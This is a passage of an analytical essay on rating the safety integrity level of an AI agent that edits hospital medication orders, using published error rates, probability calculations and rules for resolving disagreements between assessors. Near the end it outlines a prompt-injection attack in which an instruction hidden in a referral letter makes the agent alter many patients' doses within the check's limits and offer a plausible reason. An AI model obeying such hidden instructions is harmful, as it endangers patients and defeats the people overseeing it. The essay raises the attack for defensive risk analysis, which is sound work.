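5. Record how far apart the ratings are, and why.
6. Vary the doubtful inputs and see whether the level changes.
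7. Choose a level.
8. Attach the evidence that the level requires.
9. Name the events that will force a new rating.

### The deployment and its hazards

The agent reads the records of adult inpatients and edits their medication orders, for example by lowering a dose when kidney test results worsen. A conventional program compares each new dose with the limits for that drug. A pharmacist then approves or rejects the order. Ordinary software keeps the agent out of children's records.

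The description should also cover misuse the hospital can foresee, such as a pharmacist approving a whole screen of orders with one click. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing down the foreseeable misuse of a military AI system before defining what the system must achieve.

Khlaaf supplies a template for the list of hazards, in which each entry records the hazard's source, the event that triggers it, the people and assets involved, the possible effects, and a risk rating before and after any remedy. She also warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended. An agent that correctly applies an outdated dosing protocol meets its specification and still harms patients, so the list needs to include hazards that arise when the agent works as specified.

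The rest of the example covers one hazard, a dose wrong enough to cause harm. A wrong drug at a normal dose would need its own rating, because the dose check would not catch it.

### Rating the hazard

| Input | Rating | What two teams might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 1 in 10 wrong doses that get through causes serious harm | Whether a nurse would notice in time |
| Exposure | 400,000 orders a year, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmfully wrong | Whether the test records resemble those on the wards |
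| Authority | Orders take effect only after approval | Whether urgent orders skip approval at night |
| Chance of a catch | The pharmacist misses 1 in 10, and so does the dose check | Whether the pharmacist opens the patient's record or reads a summary |

To rate authority, the teams could use the five-step scale in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). It runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. An agent that carries out a plan with human checkpoints is at 2, and one with delegated authority over outside actions for long periods is at 3. The hospital's agent is at 2 by day, but arguably at 3 at night if urgent orders then take effect without a pharmacist.

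Authority does not get a number of its own in the calculation, since it determines which checks stand between the agent and the patient. Counting it separately would count the pharmacist twice. The multiplication works as in layer of protection analysis:

*400,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04 serious harms per year*

That is one every 25 years. If the hospital's board tolerates 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years, the hospital needs a further 40-fold reduction. A new safeguard may therefore fail at most once in every 40 times it is needed, which is in the SIL 1 range.

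The SIL bands here only express the size of the gap in familiar units. Calling a safeguard "SIL 1" would imply development work that nobody has specified for a language model. The table for rare demands also applies only up to one demand a year. On these figures, 0.4 wrong doses a year would reach the new safeguard, but some plausible changes to the inputs raise that to 20.

### How often a pharmacist catches an error

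The pharmacist's miss rate is probably the least certain number in the calculation. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had two junior pharmacists review 213 real prescriptions from a Chinese hospital. Without help, they missed 28 (45 percent) of the 62 that senior colleagues had judged inappropriate. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 fictional cases containing 91 errors, and pharmacists working alone found only 46 percent of them.

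A grossly wrong dose may be easier to spot than these errors. Most of the inappropriate prescriptions in the Chinese sample were for drugs that did not fit the diagnosis, and only 11 had a wrong dose. But the pharmacists in Ong and colleagues' study identified dosing problems only 52 percent of the time.

In the Chinese study, a language model that screened prescriptions cut the number of misses from 28 to one. The model had flagged all 62 bad prescriptions, so the pharmacists never had to catch an error it had missed. The hospital's pharmacist is in a different position because the agent that made the mistake also wrote the order.

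Experiments with faulty advice come closer to this. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. The students missed 49 percent of the errors without computer support and 8 percent when the computer gave correct warnings. When it failed to warn about the real error and flagged a safe drug instead, they missed 78 percent, although they had been told always to double-check.

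Experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw ratings from a supposed AI. When the ratings were wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists read correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent.

One trial found a much smaller effect. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 pharmacists compare photographs of pills with a reference picture. The pharmacists missed 18.8 percent of wrong pills without AI, 23.3 percent when an AI wrongly approved them, and 16.7 percent when the AI wrongly approved them but also displayed how uncertain it was. Each pharmacist saw only two wrongly approved pills, so the last two rates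 are seven and five misses out of 30. Matching pictures is also simpler than judging whether a dose suits a patient.

All these experiments probably overstate how well people catch errors, because errors were common in them. About a quarter of the pill pictures and 29 percent of the Chinese prescriptions were wrong, whereas the agent gets one order in 10,000 harmfully wrong. A pharmacist who reviews 200 orders a day would see one such order every 50 working days on average. If the dose check has already stopped nine out of ten, the pharmacist would see one every 500 working days, or about every two years. Few people stay alert that long for something so rare. The hospital should assume that its pharmacists miss at least half of the harmful orders that reach them until its own tests show otherwise.

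### The dose check and the problem of shared failure

The dose check deserves similar suspicion. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, tested a commercial product that warns about unsafe orders. At factory settings, it caught every dosing error in the test. As hospitals had set it up in 2018, it caught about 80 percent on average, and individual hospitals ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The hospitals had chosen which warnings to switch on. A supplier's test result is therefore weak evidence of how well the check will work on a particular ward, just as installing a "SIL 3 pump" does not guarantee that a plant is safe.

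Multiplying the two miss rates also assumes that the checks fail independently. The medical students' results suggest the opposite, since people relax when the computer stays silent. Nuclear engineers have a rule of thumb for this, from a 1983 handbook on human error known as THERP. If a person would miss an error with probability *k* when working independently, the probability after an earlier check has failed is:

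*a + (1 − a) × k*

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The handbook sets it at 0.05 for low, about 0.14 for moderate and 0.5 for high dependence. With high dependence, a pharmacist who normally misses 10 percent of errors would miss 55 percent of those that the dose check has let through.

The formula was meant for successive human actions, so applying it to a program and a person goes beyond its intended use. Its values are also guesses. Engineers have used them for four decades, but Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the values never had a documented basis. Their estimates, from students operating a simulated nuclear plant, range from 0.20 to 1.00 across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate depends on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, which is far too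 few to pick a value, but none supports the assumption of independence.

### Testing the rating

Changing these inputs moves the hospital's rating across three levels:

| Change to the starting assumptions | Serious harms per year | Further reduction needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 40-fold | SIL 1 |
| The dose check misses 1 in 5 | 0.08 | 80-fold | SIL 1 |
| One order in five skips the pharmacist | 0.11 | 112-fold | SIL 2 |
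| The pharmacist misses half | 0.2 | 200-fold | SIL 2 |
| The pharmacist misses 55 percent of what the dose check lets through | 0.22 | 220-fold | SIL 2 |
| The pharmacist misses half, and 1 in 1,000 orders is harmfully wrong | 2 | 2,000-fold | SIL 3 |

On the published evidence, SIL 2 is a better starting point than SIL 1. The hospital can also use the table to decide what to measure. Suppose two teams assigned levels that differ by one because the first assumed that the pharmacist misses 10 percent of harmful orders and the second assumed 50 percent. They could settle this by slipping 20 harmful test orders into the pharmacists' queue and cancelling them before they reach a ward. The first team would expect two misses and the second ten. Six or more misses would occur in only about one in 90 such tests if the first team is right, and five or fewer in about one in 50 if the second is right.

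To check whether the agent makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 orders, specialists could review 3,000 of its orders, as the formula for failure-free tests requires. At the 2.33 minutes per prescription that Liu and colleagues measured for unaided pharmacists, the review would take about 117 hours. If the reviewers catch only half of the errors, they would need to review 6,000 orders.

### Settling what remains

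Some disagreements will remain. If they arise because the teams accept different amounts of risk, the board has to decide, since its members are accountable for the result.

But suppose five assessors from the two teams disagree for other reasons. Three choose SIL 1, one chooses SIL 2 and one chooses SIL 3. Taking the highest rating gives SIL 3, and the median gives SIL 1.

The third possibility is to choose the level with the lowest expected cost. Treat the votes as probabilities, so that the hazard really needs SIL 1 with probability 0.6, SIL 2 with 0.2 and SIL 3 with 0.2. Let each level of unnecessary strictness cost 1 unit. The best choice then depends on how much each missing level costs:

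| Cost of each missing level | Expected cost of SIL 1 | Expected cost of SIL 2 | Expected cost of SIL 3 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | SIL 1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | SIL 2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | SIL 3 |

In the middle row, for example, SIL 2 is one level too strict with probability 0.6 and one level too lenient with probability 0.2, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2.

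The median rating is the best choice when a missing level is as bad as an unnecessary one. If a missing level is more than four times as bad, the highest rating is the best choice. People who argue about which rule to use are therefore often disagreeing about how bad each mistake is, without saying so.

Each rule has a weakness. Taking the median overrides a lone assessor who has noticed something real, such as a ward that weighs patients in pounds. With two ratings, the median may also fall between levels. Taking the highest rating gives stricter results as the panel grows. If each assessor independently has a 10 percent chance of rating too high, the chance of at least one such rating is 19 percent for a panel of two and 65 percent for a panel of ten. A manager who wants a lenient result can therefore invite fewer assessors. Using expected cost avoids both problems but treats a handful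 of votes as probabilities, which is wrong if the assessors share a mistake.

Toh and Jain rate a system on its capability, autonomy, domain of use, and usage and safety record, then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. A low-risk rating on one feature therefore cannot offset a high-risk rating on another, as it can when assessors add points. But if assessors have a 10 percent chance of overrating each feature, the final tier will be too high in up to 34 percent of cases.

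For the hospital, expected cost is the most transparent rule, because the board has to state how much worse it considers an injured patient than an unnecessary safeguard. If the board cannot agree on a figure, it should use the highest rating that an assessor can justify in writing.

### Choosing a level and attaching evidence

The board should scrutinize the target as closely as the estimate. People make medication errors without an agent, and Lester and colleagues cite a rate of 1.5 percent for dispensing. If doctors now make more harmful changes than the agent would, a hospital that rejects the agent for missing its target may keep the more dangerous arrangement. The board should therefore compare the agent's estimated rate of harm with the present rate, estimated in the same way. A lower rate is a good argument for using the agent, but the hospital should still add a cheap safeguard.

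Suppose the board settles on SIL 2, with a 200-fold reduction. It could commission a second, separate program to block dangerous doses. By the same formula, this program would have to stop 600 harmful test orders without a miss. A 40-fold reduction would take 120 orders, and a 2,000-fold reduction would take 6,000. The test orders have to resemble the errors that get past the dose check and the pharmacist, and those errors are likely to be subtle. Stopping 600 tenfold overdoses is little evidence that the program would catch a dose that is wrong only for a patient with failing kidneys. The second program also needs its own source for the patient's weight, or one wrong entry will defeat both programs.

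Reducing the agent's authority may be easier. If nine in ten serious harms would involve insulin, opioids, blood thinners or a few other drugs, barring the agent from ordering them lowers the required risk reduction from 200-fold to 20-fold, which moves the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

Each number in the calculation then becomes a claim with evidence attached. For example, the claim that pharmacists catch half of the errors refers to the seeded orders, their date and the wards involved. Kapusta and colleagues organise assurance around such claims, which all support one general claim that the system achieves its purpose without unacceptable risk. They let each organisation decide what risk is acceptable. When a claim lacks evidence, Toh and Jain sensibly suggest placing the system in the next tier up by default until the evidence arrives.

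### When to rate again

Kapusta and colleagues call for a new assessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unforeseen risk. For the hospital, major changes include a new version of the model, a new ward, wider permissions, different settings in the dose check and a heavier workload for the pharmacists. Further training of the model also counts, even on the hospital's own harmless records. Toh and Jain cite experiments by Qi and colleagues in which further training on benign data weakened a model's safety behaviour.

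Serious injuries would be too rare to reveal a problem quickly, so the hospital should count the errors that the checks catch. If 40 orders a year are harmfully wrong, the dose check and the pharmacists should together catch about 38, or about three a month. Nine or more in a month would happen by chance only about once in 200 months, so nine is a reasonable trigger for a new rating. If the agent's error rate rose tenfold, the count would almost certainly reach nine in the first month.

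A falling count is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the pharmacists may have stopped looking for errors. Regularly planting orders with known errors can distinguish the two, and it also gives the pharmacists something to find.

### Who should assign the level

Toh and Jain compare three candidates for assigning tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators have authority but are slow and have to use coarse thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, which would certify tiers against published evaluations. Their tiers govern who may obtain an AI system, not how much evidence a deployment needs, but the same three candidates could assign the hospital's rating.

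The developer is the least suitable party to assign the level. It knows the model best but doesn't know the hospital's wards, and it benefits from a low rating. An independent body is better suited to rating models than deployments. There are few models but too many deployments for it to rate, and an outsider could easily miss that night orders skip the pharmacist. The hospital's own staff know these details, but they may want the agent badly enough to rate it leniently.

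Dividing the work would be better. A regulator could set the tolerable risk and the evidence required for each level, so that hospitals don't choose targets to suit their budgets. The hospital would produce the first rating, and an independent assessor would produce the second without seeing the first. As in IEC 61508, stricter levels could require a more independent assessor. The developer would have to supply test results and announce changes to the model.

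American hospitals already have something similar for prescribing software. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit, runs the test that Co and colleagues used, and almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024. Hospitals enter fictitious patients and unsafe orders into their own systems and record which warnings appear. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders, which makes cheating harder. A central body could write similar tests for medication agents, and each hospital could run them on its own wards. Because the hospitals would record their own results, an assessor should repeat a sample of the tests.

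### Where the procedure fails

The procedure assumes that errors occur at a steady rate, which is not true when someone attacks the system. In a *prompt injection* attack, for example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a referral letter that makes the agent change the doses of every patient whose record contains the letter. The figure of 1 in 10,000 covers only ordinary records. The attacker can also keep each dose within the limits of the dose check and give the pharmacist a plausible reason for it.

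A plausible reason can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions and then saw a model's answer with its sources. Overall, their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought the sources did not support the model, and in only 8 of 23 where they thought the sources did. The numbers are small, and the model's better-supported mistakes may have been harder to recognise, but an attacker would choose mistakes of that kind.

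Khlaaf explains that safety methods struggle here because safety work aims to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security work aims to protect the system from hostile surroundings. A deployment needs both, and separate teams may each overlook risks that involve both. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers look for familiar software flaws in a robot and a safety board checks its mechanical parts, but neither group asks whether a manipulated sensor reading could make the robot move dangerously. The hospital should have people attack the agent before it goes live, and should limit how many orders the agent can change in an hour. That limit caps the damage even if nobody can estimate the chance of an attack.

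Rating one hospital at a time also misses risks that hospitals share. If 1,000 hospitals each meet the target of 0.001 serious harms a year, they should expect one a year between them, which may be acceptable. But if they all use the same model, a faulty update could reach all of them on the same night. A regulator or the developer has to assess this shared risk.

The calculation is useless for catastrophes. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance that its model helps somebody cause a deadly epidemic by multiplying five factors, each of which could be ten times too high or too low. The result could then be 100,000 times too high or too low. That range would span ten levels, but the scale has only four, and there is no record of past epidemics caused this way to narrow it. Even if two teams agree on a number, they may both have taken it from the same report.

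The first two steps remain useful in such cases. A developer can still decide who may use the model and what it may do, and ask two teams to list the ways it could cause a disaster. The developer then has to set the safeguards by severity and authority alone, as the American military standard does for software with an unknown failure rate. Toh and Jain go further and want a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, regardless of who has access or on what terms. Someone would have to set that ceiling, again without a usable failure rate.
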